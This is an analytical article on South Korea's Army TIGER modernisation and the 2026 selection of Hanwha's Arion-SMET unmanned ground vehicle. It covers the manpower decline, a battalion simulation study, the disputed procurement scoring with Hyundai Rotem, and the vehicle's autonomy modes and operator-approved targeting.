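# South Korea's purchase of unmanned ground vehicles for Army TIGER

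## Army TIGER and how its equipment is bought

Army TIGER is the South Korean Army's programme to make its combat brigades mobile and networked by 2040, with artificial intelligence (AI) helping commanders and with drones and ground robots working beside soldiers. These robots include unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which carry nobody aboard and are controlled by a remote operator, their own software, or both. In July 2026 the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which manages the country's weapons purchases and development, picked Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, a six-wheeled electric vehicle, as the first UGV that South Korea will buy in quantity. DAPA signed the contract on 4 September, while the Army was still designing the brigades that will use the vehicle.

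### What would change in an infantry battalion

TIGER stands for "Transformative Innovation of Ground forces Enhanced by the 4th industrial Revolution technology". *Battalion-Scale Combat Effectiveness Study of Army TIGER Improvement Using AWAM* (Yoon, You and Kim, 2024) lists three aims for the programme: mobility, networking and AI support for decisions. They are easiest to understand by how each would change a battalion, an infantry unit of several hundred soldiers.

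For mobility, troops at every level of the unit would ride in wheeled armoured vehicles and small tactical vehicles, so that the battalion reaches the fight sooner and keeps a faster tempo once there.

Networking would change scouting the most. The battalion would send a drone or a dog-like robot where it now sends a patrol, and pictures and speech would immediately reach anyone who can act on them, including the artillery further back. Individual soldiers are part of the same network through personal equipment that the Army calls the Warrior Platform (infrared devices, magnifying sights and target indicators).

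The AI part is software that assesses incoming reports and proposes a response. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes its use in an exercise at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, on 14 October 2026. A drone found an enemy position, the software recommended weapons, officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander gave the order, and a 120 mm mortar fired.

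The Arion-SMET is what DAPA calls a multipurpose unmanned vehicle, a small UGV for surveillance, carrying supplies and casualties, and fire support. At Yangpyeong, vehicles of this class went ahead of the troops to look for threats, together with drones laying smoke, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The vehicles later brought supplies up to a position that the soldiers had captured.

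### The shortage of soldiers

The Army is pursuing Army TIGER mainly because it has fewer young men to draw on. South Korea's standing forces, across all services, shrank from around 560,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData published in the trade magazine Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. The number of young men fit for active service fell by 29 per cent over a decade. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) expects that number to reach "the 100,000 range" by 2038.

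Longer-term projections are less reliable. Army Recognition's *South Korea deploys new unmanned K-CEV combat engineering vehicle* gives about 290,000 active troops in 2030, 260,000 in 2035 and a total force of about 270,000 in 2040. The 2030 figure would mean losing 160,000 people in five years, after a loss of 110,000 in the previous six, and the 2040 figure would mean a small recovery. The figures may not all count the same people, but there is little dispute that the force is shrinking.

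Tushar Mangure, an analyst at GlobalData, calls the requirement for UGVs "arithmetic rather than doctrine" and argues that neither longer service nor reorganised units can make up for a decline of this size. In Mangure's view, machines therefore have to take over work inside the squad, such as carrying loads, scouting routes and moving the wounded, so that soldiers can return to fighting. The Army reasons similarly. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) reports that its Logistics Command described AI-based robots as "a key means of addressing personnel shortages". Dawn's *South Korea plans to deploy AI, drones to breach enemy minefields* (2026) quotes an Army official who linked unmanned systems to declining manpower as well as to lower risk.

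However, if every robot needs a soldier to drive it, the manpower saving is much smaller than a count of machines suggests. The robot keeps that soldier further from danger but leaves the squad no larger. It might still be worth having, since one vehicle can carry what would otherwise take several people. Major General Lee Kyung-jin, who heads the policy office at Army headquarters, told reporters at Yangpyeong that the Army wants each operator to run several machines instead of one, as at present. Bahk lists the shortage of operators among the problems that Army leaders said they must still solve. How far a UGV relieves the manpower shortage therefore depends a good deal on how much it can do unattended.

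### From one brigade to many small trials

The Army originally planned to prove the concept in one brigade before extending it to the others. In June 2022 it formally set up the Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade inside the 25th Infantry Division at Yangju, north of Seoul. That August, Grevatt reported in *RoK Army sets up ‘Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade' to lead AI integration* that combat trials would start in 2024, the brigade would become operational in 2025, and the Army would then gradually convert all its combat brigades by 2040. The defence ministry made the conversion conditional on the trials succeeding.

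Ground robots had little to do with the brigade's early public appearances. *South Korean army showcases future fighting force* (Kajal, February 2023) describes the brigade training with an American Stryker unit (infantry in wheeled armoured vehicles) at Paju, near the North Korean border. The equipment a ministry spokesperson named was K808 wheeled armoured vehicles, anti-tank missiles, drones and the Warrior Platform. The spokesperson also repeated the 2040 goal, and *A Study on the Application of Mission Engineering* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2024) gives the same date for all combat units.

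According to the 25th Division, UGVs were used in an outdoor combat scenario for the first time in March 2025. The drill, part of a yearly exercise with the United States, rehearsed the capture of a North Korean site suspected of holding weapons of mass destruction. More than 500 soldiers took part, with about 50 pieces of equipment. The Asia Business Daily's *'Utilization of Manned and Unmanned Integrated Combat Systems'* reports that drones located the garrison, which was attacked with rifle-carrying drones, missiles and mortars. Multipurpose unmanned vehicles and bomb-disposal robots then opened lanes through barbed wire and mines under cover of smoke.

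That day, the division's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Jang Yun-seong, said the Army was still evaluating whether soldiers survive better when they operate alongside robots than when they send the robots in first (Hwang, 2025, *Drones, robots take lead in South Korea-US joint drill*). The answer affects what the Army needs a UGV to do. A vehicle that goes first needs to find its way and keep its radio link far from the squad, while one that stays alongside mostly needs to keep pace and carry things. The robots went first in the exercises that the Army showed in February and October 2026.

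By then the programme had a new label. Army TIGER+ was in use by 26 February 2026, when the Army held its first live drill with the K-CEV, an armoured engineering vehicle that can operate without a crew. The Straits Times describes TIGER+ as an expanded modernisation effort with the same 2040 horizon. The fullest account of it is NewsTomato's *육군, AI·로봇 결합한 2040년 미래군 청사진 공개…유무인복합부대 전환 가속* (2026), which lists six priorities:

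- reform of the Army based on experience in the field
- units organised around unmanned systems
- robots and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines in the real world), tied to the government's industrial projects
- closer work with ministries, companies and universities
- the training of 500,000 "drone warriors"
- a "digital backbone", meaning one network for drones, robots, sensors and command software, which would start in small units and spread to larger ones

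Some of these are closer to slogans than plans, but the test units are more substantial. On 28 January 2026 the Army launched an experimental unmanned combat unit with six elements: drones, counter-drone work, robots, cyber and electromagnetic operations, networks, and support. *육군, 유무인복합분대 실증부대 출범…분대급 첫 무인체계 통합* (오, 2026) reported that the Army launched another test unit on 29 July, with the 11th Maneuver Division at Hongcheon in Gangwon Province. This unit is testing a mixed squad of soldiers, drones, legged robots and an unmanned vehicle, an arrangement military writers call manned-unmanned teaming. The machines enter dangerous ground first and the soldiers concentrate on surveillance, reconnaissance and command, according to 서울신문's *[포토] 미래 전장 대비 ‘유무인복합분대 실증부대’* (2026). The Army plans to repeat the trial with a company-sized unit in 2027 and a battalion-sized one in 2028, and to expand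 its TIGER+ pilot units to 14 types.

The Army seems to have moved from using one brigade as a template to running many small experiments that grow. It is less clear what happened to the original condition. An Army photograph in Hwang's April 2026 article shows a pilot brigade combat team still experimenting with a UGV and two quadruped robots, a year after the brigade's planned operational date. NewsTomato's account of the October presentation repeats the 2040 aim but gives no result from the brigade's trials. The Arion-SMET should reach units in 2027 and 2028, while the Army is testing whether mixed companies and battalions work.

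In October 2026 the Army told parliament that it would turn all its units into AI-based "smart units" by 2034, 이 (2026) reported in *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*. That plan is about linking the Army's information systems, and about a smartphone-like terminal on which a soldier could do paperwork, fly a drone or process a target. It sets no earlier deadline for converting the combat brigades.

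### What the 2024 simulation measured

Yoon and colleagues tried to quantify the concept because they thought the Army's plan lacked a logical basis. They write that the Army had relied on listing the capabilities it ought to have and had paid too little attention to the enemy's threat. All three teach at the Army's own academy, whose research institute funded the work. These ties make their criticism more striking, but are also a reason for some caution about the favourable results.

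The researchers used the Army Weapon Effectiveness Analysis Model (AWAM), a wargame program that KIDA developed from the American JANUS model and adapted to Korea's mountains. AWAM simulates each weapon system separately as it moves, detects, fires and takes damage. The researchers modeled an infantry battalion, assuming that all the planned equipment had arrived on schedule and that the mobility and networking worked fully. They simulated eight hours of fighting against an enemy in mountainous terrain, with the battalion attacking in one case and defending in the other, and ran each case 30 times to even out the effects of chance. The enemy had its present equipment in the first round, and in the second it also had as many drones as the battalion, with equal capabilities.

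| Measure | Attack | Defence | Attack, enemy with drones | Defence, enemy with drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy units identified | 30.43% | 29.43% | – | – |
| Battalion's units surviving | 67.41% | 83.60% | 53.29% | 66.13% |
| Battalion's scouting units surviving | 30.47% | 36.02% | – | – |
| Loss exchange ratio | 1.24 | 3.19 | 0.796 | 1.589 |
| Ground gained, or enemy advance prevented | 100% | 33.78% | – | – |
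| Enemy units killed per 100 artillery rounds | 12.64 | 20.85 | 11.03 | 16.87 |
| High-value targets destroyed | 9.35% | 34.29% | – | – |

The loss exchange ratio is the share of its force that the enemy lost, divided by the share that the battalion lost. A ratio above 1 means the battalion lost a smaller share than the enemy. Yoon and colleagues read 0.796 as 0.796 enemy units lost for each battalion unit lost, but this is only correct if both sides start with equal numbers, because the formula divides shares rather than unit counts.

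Enemy losses can be estimated from the ratio if the loss rate is the share of units that did not survive. On that assumption, the attacking battalion lost 32.6 per cent of its units in the first round and the enemy about 40 per cent. Once the enemy had drones, the battalion lost 46.7 per cent and the enemy about 37 per cent. In defence, the battalion's losses doubled from 16.4 to 33.9 per cent, while the enemy's stayed a little above 50. The battalion still destroyed roughly the same share of the enemy as before, so almost all of the fall in the ratio came from its own extra losses. In this model, an Army TIGER battalion that attacks an enemy with comparable drones loses a larger share of its units than the enemy does.

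That result may be too pessimistic. The researchers say the second round probably overstates the enemy's ability, because they think the enemy lacks the resupply, batteries, trained operators and communications to use drones as well as the battalion would. They also treat its figures as a rough indication of direction. The results also count each drone shot down as one lost unit. Most of the battalion's drones were shot down, so the upgraded battalion had a lower survival rate in defence than the old one, though a commander might willingly accept such losses.

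The improvements over the old battalion look large in the paper's summary: 1.55 times better at identifying the enemy, 7.58 times better at reaching its objectives and 2.89 times better at precision strikes. The 7.58-fold improvement is partly due to a very low starting point. In defence, the old battalion held back only 2.81 per cent of the enemy's advance. The new figure of 33.78 per cent is twelve times higher, but the enemy still covers two thirds of the distance. Identification improved mainly because of drones, while the infantry's existing scouts contributed about as much as before. Better identification then gave the artillery more targets, because the network passed them on at once.

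The researchers left out the AI component because AWAM could not represent it adequately, yet they partly credit AI, along with mobility and networking, for the better identification. The study gives some support to buying drones, wheeled vehicles and a fast link to the guns, and its results are a clear warning about an enemy that also has drones. No result isolates the effect of a ground robot, so the study is not evidence for the Arion-SMET.

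### Who decides, and the ways to buy

Yoon and colleagues hoped that simulations like theirs would help to justify weapons when a service requests them, when the military approves the request, and when the state acquires them. A different body is in charge at each stage. The Army states what it needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the final say on requirements, and they kept that authority over drones when the defence ministry reorganised its drone command in November 2026, as Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*. DAPA then runs the competition and signs the contract, and the Army's test group tries out the candidate products. A DAPA committee, the programme planning and management subcommittee, formally chooses the winner. It voted for Hanwha on 16 July 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 병사 대신 먼저 달린다⋯우리 군 ‘무인전투차량’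 아리온스멧 공개*.

The testers check each product against the required operational capability, the minimum performance that the military sets in advance, such as a certain speed or range. They judge a product fit for combat use if it meets every minimum, and other strengths cannot make up for missing one. If two products both pass, DAPA needs another basis for choosing between them.

The Arion-SMET came through an ordinary purchase, in which the state chooses among vehicles that companies have already built, largely at their own risk. This method is quick but limits the military to what the market offers.

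Development is the slower route, used for equipment that does not exist yet. The state funds and supervises the design work. South Korea took this route for its unmanned search vehicle, a scouting UGV for mechanised infantry divisions and armoured brigades. According to Aju Business Daily, exploratory development to prove the key technologies ended in April 2021, and the next phase, under the state-run Agency for Defense Development, was scheduled to run until September 2026. Any mass production would come after that.

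Rapid demonstration acquisition is a DAPA scheme for existing products that no unit has used. DAPA buys a few, troops try them, and a larger order may follow. In July 2021, for example, Hyundai Rotem, which later lost the bidding to Hanwha, delivered two multipurpose UGVs through DAPA for six months of military testing. Aju Business Daily described them as the first unmanned vehicles South Korean troops had received. Acquisition routes can also be combined. Hanwha developed the K-CEV under a fast-track research programme, and a six-month field pilot is to determine whether the Army orders up to 150.

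TIGER+ would push the whole system towards the trial-first approach. Under what the Army calls "Transformation in Contact", units would test a technology in the field, and the Army would base its requirements on the results. In an ordinary purchase, the military first sets minimum requirements, and the product has to meet them. DAPA bought the Arion-SMET this older way, and the mixed squad's first trial started 13 days after the subcommittee's vote. What the squads in Gangwon learn about how a UGV should behave will come too late to change the requirements for this contract, but it could still affect how the Army uses the vehicles and what it asks for next.

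## How Hanwha Aerospace won the vehicle competition

Hyundai Rotem and Hanwha had both spent years showing prototypes to soldiers before DAPA opened the competition in April 2024. Both vehicles passed the Army's tests, so the choice depended on a comparison of their maximum performance. The two firms disagreed about how DAPA should score that comparison, which delayed the purchase for more than a year.

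### Why both firms claim to be first

Hyundai Rotem got its vehicle to the troops first. Kim's *Hyundai Rotem readies Multipurpose Unmanned Ground Vehicle for delivery* reports that in November 2020 the company announced a contract to supply two multipurpose unmanned vehicles within six months. The contract came under DAPA's rapid demonstration acquisition scheme. Shukla's *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army* puts the programme's budget at 4 billion won, but the competing companies offered their vehicles for free because they wanted a delivery record. The evaluation ended in a tie, and Asia Economy's *Unmanned Vehicle Competition Between Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem for Orders* reports that Hyundai Rotem won the contract at rock-paper-scissors.

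Hyundai Rotem delivered the two vehicles in July 2021. They weighed less than two tonnes and could carry a little over 200 kg or a casualty. Dominguez and Kim's *Hyundai Rotem delivers two MPUGVs for RoKA trials* reports that the company called them the Army's first UGVs. The Army then tested them for six months, partly along the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. In January 2022 Hyundai Rotem announced that it had handed the vehicles over to the Army and that the trials had confirmed their value for surveillance and reconnaissance, though this is the manufacturer's own assessment.

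Hanwha was not far behind. An Army unit that specialises in unmanned systems had already tried an earlier Hanwha prototype, which could avoid obstacles, navigate by itself, detect gunfire and shoot. In 2021 the company was building a faster six-wheeled successor. Kim's *Hanwha Defense readies improved MPUGV prototype for RoKA trials* gives DAPA's specifications as 40 km/h on roads, 20 km/h across country and more than double the old vehicle's 200 kg load. Dominguez and Cazalet's *Hanwha Defense's I-MPUGV prototype begins trials with South Korean army* reports that the 5th Infantry Division began trying this prototype in October 2021.

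Hanwha then looked for an American customer. It demonstrated the Arion-SMET at Camp Humphreys, a US base south of Seoul, in late 2022. In December 2023 the US military tested the vehicle in Hawaii under Foreign Comparative Testing, a Pentagon programme for evaluating equipment made by companies in allied countries. Arthur (2024) noted in *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks* that no Korean UGV had previously reached an American evaluation for possible adoption.

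Each firm could therefore claim a first, depending on how it was defined. Hyundai Rotem supplied the first UGVs that the South Korean Army used, and its spokesperson told Arthur that no other UGV had been "in actual operation for more than two years" in Korea. Hanwha could cite the American evaluation, and after its victory a spokesperson said on 20 July 2026 that the Arion-SMET would also become the Army's first operational UGV, as Mandal reported in *Hanwha's Arion-SMET UGV selected for Korean army requirement*. That claim is fair if "operational" means that the state buys the vehicle in quantity for ordinary units, but more doubtful if it covers any vehicle that soldiers use on duty, since Shukla reports that Hyundai Rotem's two vehicles went to the Army for surveillance along the Demilitarized Zone.

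### The tender and the Army's tests

In April 2024, DAPA invited bids to supply an unspecified number of vehicles to the Army and the Marine Corps, with a budget of 49.63 billion won. Bids were due by 2 May, and production was to finish by December 2026. DAPA said it would use a "comprehensive evaluation", negotiating with the bidders, testing their vehicles and choosing on the combined results. NewsTomato's *한화에어로 500억 규모 첫 다목적 무인차량 사업 수주* (2026) places this tender in the rapid demonstration scheme as well, but DAPA calls it a "domestic purchase project".

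The sum is small for a defence contract, but NewsTomato expects follow-on orders worth more than ten times as much, and a vehicle already in service at home is easier to sell abroad. This helps to explain why two large companies competed so hard for the contract.

The specifications reported in the press favoured Hanwha's vehicle, but they are a poor guide to the bids. Asia Economy's article from April 2024 gives the Arion-SMET a top speed of 43 km/h on paved roads and 34 km/h on unpaved ones, and the HR-Sherpa 30 km/h on flat ground and 10 km/h on rough ground. Hyundai Rotem declined to tell Arthur which vehicle it would offer, and it may well have improved on the older design. The reported payload of Hanwha's vehicle also changed, from 550 kg in the 2024 article to about 450 kg in NewsTomato's report on the selection.

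The Army Test and Evaluation Group tested the actual vehicles from September 2024 to February 2025 and judged both fit for combat use, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha's Arionsmet Successfully Completes Army Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Performance Verification Evaluation Independently* (2026). Because both had passed, DAPA still needed a basis for choosing between them.

DAPA planned to choose a winner using six performance measures, called the Type A items, and hoped to do so in the first half of 2025. The measures include maximum speed and range. *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정* (최, 2026) also lists payload and remote-control distance, which is how far the vehicle can go from its operator. Public accounts do not name the other two.

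### The lower of two figures

For the Type A items, each firm had arranged tests of its own vehicle and put the results in its proposal. DAPA also intended to have the actual vehicles measured, but the tender did not explain how these measurements would affect the score. The most detailed account of what came next is 비즈한국's *Will this become the next KDDX project?*, an undated article, apparently from April 2025, with a machine-translated English version. (KDDX is a destroyer programme that had stalled because DAPA could not settle on a contractor.) The article says DAPA told the firms at the end of the previous month that a measurement would count only if it was worse than the figure in the proposal. 최 describes the same rule, with the proposal figure as a ceiling.

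In other words, DAPA would credit a vehicle with the lower of its two figures:

credited figure = min(proposed figure, measured figure)

비즈한국 gives the example of a vehicle with a proposed top speed of 40 km/h that reaches 60 km/h in the test. DAPA would credit it with only 40 km/h. The table adds a competitor to show how this could change a ranking. All the table's figures are invented, and neither vehicle represents a real bid.

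| Invented example | Proposed speed | Measured speed | Credit under DAPA's 2025 rule | Credit if the measurement counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 40 km/h | 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Vehicle B | 50 km/h | 48 km/h | 48 km/h | 48 km/h |

Vehicle B wins by 8 km/h under DAPA's rule but loses by 12 km/h if the measurement counts in full. This reversal on speed might not decide a real competition with six items. That would depend on how many points each item carried, which DAPA has not published.

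Vehicle B, whose maker exaggerated slightly, scores 48 under both rules. Measuring the vehicle is enough to catch a firm that promises too much, so the ceiling is not needed for that. The two rules give different scores only when a vehicle does better than its maker's figures.

Hyundai Rotem wanted DAPA to recognise such results in full, while Hanwha wanted credit capped at what each firm had proposed. Neither 최 nor Yang, in *'Hanwha Aerospace vs. Hyundai Rotem' Showdown*, gives Hanwha's reasons at any length, but there is a respectable case for its position. Every bidder had to submit its proposal by the same deadline, so a firm that receives credit for more than it proposed has in effect improved its bid after the competition began. Also, if the contract holds a firm only to the 40 km/h in its proposal, one test vehicle reaching 60 km/h does not guarantee that the production vehicles the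 Army receives will do the same.

Hyundai Rotem objected that the firms had produced their proposal figures in different environments. 비즈한국 reports that each firm chose its own private certification body. Asia Economy's 2026 article, based on a Hanwha announcement, instead says the firms followed prescribed procedures at a DAPA-designated institute. If that is right, the proposal figures were more comparable than Hyundai Rotem suggested. But the track and weather could still have differed between tests, and the ceiling would correct for such differences in only one direction. A joint test could lower a figure inflated by easy conditions, but it could not raise one reduced by hard conditions.

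The timing made this worse. According to 비즈한국, the firms learned of the ceiling almost eleven months after bidding closed, when it was too late to run more ambitious tests. A firm that knew about it in advance would have submitted the highest figure it could document, because under the rule a modest figure could only lose it points. The ceiling would have been defensible if the tender had announced it, but introducing it afterwards penalised firms for caution they had no reason to think would hurt them.

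비즈한국 also cites procurement rules under which testers should evaluate the actual product wherever a prototype exists. These rules make it odd that a good test result could never help a bidder, but they do not settle the dispute, since DAPA did intend to test the vehicles.

비즈한국 reports that after two meetings in March, DAPA sent the firms a document in which they would accept the criteria and methods and promise not to object later through complaints or lawsuits. Negotiations could go ahead only if they agreed. If the report is accurate, DAPA was asking the firms to give up their means of challenging a rule they had only just seen. The translation may not convey the document's precise wording, and it is not known whether either firm signed.

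### Hyundai Rotem stays away

Hyundai Rotem formally objected in April 2025, demanding that DAPA recognise the measured results whatever the proposals contained. DAPA refused at first but later gave way to keep the project moving, and Hanwha eventually agreed, according to NewsTomato's *(단독)‘2년 지연’ 다목적 무인차량, 수차례 이의제기 끝 가격투찰 완료* (2026). The lower-figure rule may therefore have played no part in the final decision. Asia Economy's account also suggests this, since it presents the March 2026 test as a response to firms' demands. 최 and Yang do not mention a concession by DAPA and instead report that Hyundai Rotem changed its position in April 2026. Both accounts could be true if DAPA conceded the main point and Hyundai Rotem later dropped its remaining demands, but DAPA has not published the rule it finally applied.

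Those remaining demands accounted for much of the delay. Hyundai Rotem asked DAPA to compare remote-control distance even beyond what the military required, and it wanted to change how testers would measure some of the six items. It also wanted DAPA to check whether Hanwha had updated its vehicle.

That last demand came from a dispute over one of the two vehicles Hanwha had submitted for evaluation. Hyundai Rotem complained that Hanwha had taken the vehicle away and kept it for over a year, which gave it plenty of time to make improvements. Hanwha replied that it had needed the vehicle for outside events and had not tampered with it.

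The complaint mattered more if DAPA was now going to count measurements in full. Under the lower-figure rule, the secret improvements that Hyundai Rotem suspected could at most have helped the Arion-SMET reach the figures Hanwha had already proposed. After DAPA's concession to Hyundai Rotem removed that limit, any improvement since the bid could raise the vehicle's score.

Asia Economy reports that DAPA had civilian experts inspect the equipment and that they found no changes. This is the best evidence available on the question, and nothing published contradicts it. However, the article is based on an announcement by the firm that the finding cleared, and no public account describes how the experts checked. The article describes the suspicion as one about software, so it is unclear whether the experts also examined parts such as motors and batteries.

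The comparative test began on 3 March 2026 and, according to Hanwha, took about three weeks. Asia Economy reports that the test included the longer remote-control distances Hyundai Rotem had asked for. Hyundai Rotem still did not take part, and on 19 March Hanwha announced that it had completed the test alone.

In early April, as concern grew about the delay to the Army, Hyundai Rotem agreed to take part in the evaluation. 최 and Yang both report this reversal, but neither describes a later test of the HR-Sherpa, so it is unclear when testers measured the vehicle or whether they used the same track and methods as in March. This matters because Hyundai Rotem had originally complained that DAPA would be comparing figures from different conditions.

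### The decision of July 2026

Both firms submitted their prices on 24 June, in person instead of through DAPA's usual electronic system. DAPA then carried out the final evaluation, and its subcommittee chose the Arion-SMET on 16 July. Hanwha received formal notice on 28 July, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET Wins Military Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Project*.

DAPA's statement on the day explained the choice only in general terms. DAPA had considered the firms' proposals, test results, negotiations and confirmation of performance together, and had run the bidding "fairly and lawfully", NewsTomato reported. The statement included no scores, and DAPA has not published the measured figures for either vehicle, the two price bids or the weight given to price. 비즈한국 wrote in 2025 that DAPA had put performance ahead of price in its selection criteria, which suggests that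 price counted for less but does not show how much less.

Hanwha says it won on technology, performance and reliability. NewsTomato adds that the Arion-SMET reportedly went through the tests without a breakdown. This may well be true, and it would be a good reason to buy the vehicle, but there is no equivalent information about the HR-Sherpa. Nobody outside the process can tell whether Hanwha won narrowly or easily, or whether the scoring rule made any difference.

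Press reports on the decision mention no objection from Hyundai Rotem. The company may have accepted the scores, promised not to object, or wanted to stay on good terms with the agency that will run the next competition.

*1년 표류 끝···한화에어로 軍 무인차 사업자 선정* (이, 2026) puts the delay at over a year, while NewsTomato puts it at about two years. The figure depends on whether one counts the delay in choosing the vehicle or in delivering it. DAPA chose the vehicle a little over a year later than it had intended. Production was originally to finish in December 2026, but the vehicles are now due in 2027 and 2028, so some units will wait up to two years longer than planned.

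NewsTomato attributes the delay to Hyundai Rotem's repeated objections, while an industry official quoted by 비즈한국 blamed DAPA for failing to set out its methods and criteria. The official has the better argument about the original dispute, since DAPA could have avoided it with a paragraph in the tender. Hyundai Rotem bears more of the responsibility for the last few months of the delay, when it stayed away from a test that DAPA had apparently changed to meet several of the company's demands.

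In March 2026 Lee Yong-cheol, the head of DAPA, said the agency would consider penalties for firms that deliberately delay a project, and that this would require changing the law. 최 reports that no such penalty applied to this competition.

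## What the Arion-SMET does by itself and what its operator decides

The Arion-SMET can follow a soldier, drive a prepared route and come back by itself after losing contact with its operator. Its software can find a target and keep a machine gun pointed at it, but Hanwha says a person must check the target and decide whether to fire. Most of the public information comes from Hanwha, because the Army has published little about how the vehicle behaved in its tests.

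### The vehicle

The vehicle runs on batteries, carries about 450 kg and has a 7.62 mm machine gun on a remote weapon station, a mount with cameras that lets an operator aim and fire the gun from more than 10 km away. 최, reporting from a Seoul trade show in August 2026, says the wheels are driven independently, so the vehicle can turn on the spot, and the airless tyres keep rolling after a bullet hits them. The electric drive is quiet, which helps when scouting. Hanwha can add armour if the Army wants it.

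The cameras have a range of up to 5 km by day and 3 km by night. This is further than a 7.62 mm machine gun can usefully shoot, so they are worth having for reconnaissance alone. Hanwha had not disclosed the type of gun by July 2026, but Mandal reports that the defence publisher Janes believes it is the K16, a general-purpose machine gun made by SNT Motiv.

At the same trade show, Hanwha claimed a range of more than 90 km and about 100 hours of continuous operation on one charge, according to 정 (2026), in *'K-국방의 힘' 한화에어로스페이스, 軍 다목적무인차량 표준 '아리온스멧' (영상) [아이포토]*. Covering 90 km in 100 hours would mean averaging less than 1 km/h, so the 100 hours presumably apply to a parked vehicle keeping watch.

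Reports give different top speeds for the Arion-SMET. 이 gave 43 km/h in July 2026, and 최 gave 50 km/h on paved roads in August. 정 gave about 60 km/h at the same show, and *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026) gave the same figure in September. No source explains the difference, and neither report of 60 km/h mentions the surface.

Speed on rough ground probably matters more to infantry, but the published figures are for older models. European Security & Defence's *Arion-SMET conducts FCT trials* (2024) gives 22 km/h on unpaved roads for the model that US forces tested in Hawaii.

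최 describes the Arion-SMET as having six-wheel drive, but Bahk calls the vehicle that Hanwha demonstrated in September "four-wheeled". Hanwha's first vehicle of this kind, begun in 2016, had four driven wheels, but Bahk identifies the one the military chose as a third-generation model and does not explain the "four-wheeled" description.

### Five ways of driving

When the vehicle is under remote control, the operator steers it and sets its speed while watching the camera feed. This takes one person's full attention for as long as the vehicle is moving.

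The vehicle can also follow a soldier or another vehicle. Hanwha demonstrated this on 14 September 2026 at its plant in Changwon, in the south-east of the country. An employee walked across the test track and the vehicle followed the same path several metres behind, with nobody at the controls, Bahk reports. The person in front chooses the route by walking it, and the software tracks that person and adjusts the gap to the speed, so nobody has to drive. But in this mode the vehicle only goes where a soldier has just been, so it does not suit the tactic that the Army showed at Yangpyeong, where robots went ahead of the troops.

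The Arion-SMET's operator can mark waypoints on a map and let the software drive from one to the next. The operator is responsible for choosing a sensible route. 최 and Bahk do not describe what the 2026 model does when something blocks its way.

If the vehicle already has a route, the operator only has to choose the final destination, and the software reuses the existing path. The last demonstration at Changwon looked much like this. An employee loaded supplies and pressed a button on the vehicle's side, and it set off for a preset destination. Somebody still has to prepare the route beforehand, and a fallen tree or a new crater could make it unusable.

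The fifth function, EasyGO, quickly switches the vehicle from remote to autonomous driving. An operator who notices something suspicious while steering can hand over the driving and turn to the cameras or the gun. This suggests Hanwha expects one person to do both jobs and recognises that nobody can do them well at the same time. EasyGO makes that operator more effective but does not free them for other duties in the squad.

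### When the radio link fails

Hills block radio signals, so a vehicle working several kilometres from its operator in Korean terrain will sometimes lose contact. Yang's *Hanwha Defense Deploys 'Intelligent Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle' for Military Trial Operation* reports that when Hanwha's 2021 prototype lost contact, it tried to reconnect for one minute and, if that failed, drove back to where it had started. It could also relay its signals through commercial 5G and LTE phone networks.

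The 2026 model reacts earlier, warning the operator when the signal weakens, which may leave time to stop or turn back. If the link then fails, the vehicle returns by itself along its existing route. 최 does not say whether the new model still spends a minute trying to reconnect before it returns, or what it does if contact is restored on the way back.

In a hypothetical supply run, a squad on a ridge needs 300 kg of water and ammunition, and the vehicle is 4 km away with a route already stored. Soldiers load it, select the squad's position and send it off at 20 km/h. After nine minutes and 3 km, the route passes behind a hill. The operator gets a warning, but the link fails before the operator can act. The vehicle turns round and arrives back 18 minutes after it left, still carrying the whole load. The 2021 prototype would have taken 19 minutes because of its one-minute wait. The operator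 can now try another route or put up a drone to relay the signal, a method Hanwha's earlier vehicle used in Army trials in 2019.

Turning back saves the vehicle but leaves the squad without ammunition, even though the vehicle was only 1 km away and had a route to follow. Continuing might have been better, but it would have sent a machine gun towards the front with nobody able to supervise it, so turning back is a reasonable default. 최 does not distinguish between a vehicle under remote control and one that was already driving itself, and the real vehicle may behave differently in the two cases.

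An enemy could exploit this behaviour to turn back supplies by jamming the radio link. The return journey could be vulnerable too. Janes reports that the prototype relied on GPS to drive autonomously in the Army's 2021 trial, and an enemy can also jam satellite signals. Neither 최 nor Bahk mentions jamming or explains how the 2026 model would find its way back without GPS.

### Five seconds to a recommendation

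The software on the weapon station searches for and tracks targets. At Changwon it kept the gun trained on a target while the vehicle was moving. Park Byung-ho, who heads the Hanwha division responsible for the vehicle, said at the August trade show that the software now takes about five seconds to find, track and assess a target and prompt the user to fire, down from about 30. The Korean he used for "prompt" was stronger, closer to "give the user a command to fire".

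Another Hanwha manager, Park Mae-hun, who runs the company's research centre for manned-unmanned teaming, was more careful. Park told reporters at Changwon that firing requires a decision by the operator. When the identification is based on video, a person has to verify the AI's recommendation before a target can be treated as hostile.

Other descriptions of the weapon are less precise. 서울신문's *한국군 첫 무인차량, 시속 60㎞로 물자 보급·360도 기동 ‘탄성’* (2026) lists attacks that distinguish friend from foe among the vehicle's abilities. EDR Magazine's *Hanwha Defense*, an article on the 2022 model, describes a weapon station that could locate the source of gunfire and fire back in that direction. Under either description, an operator could still give the final approval. But software that labels a figure as an enemy has already made much of the judgement that Park Mae-hun wants a person to verify.

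Before firing, the operator has to check whether the figure on the screen is a civilian, a wounded or surrendering enemy, or a member of the operator's own squad. The operator also has to check whether friendly troops are behind the target and whether the orders in force allow firing. The camera picture helps with some of these checks, but others depend on knowing where everybody else is, and finding the target sooner with software doesn't make any of them easier.

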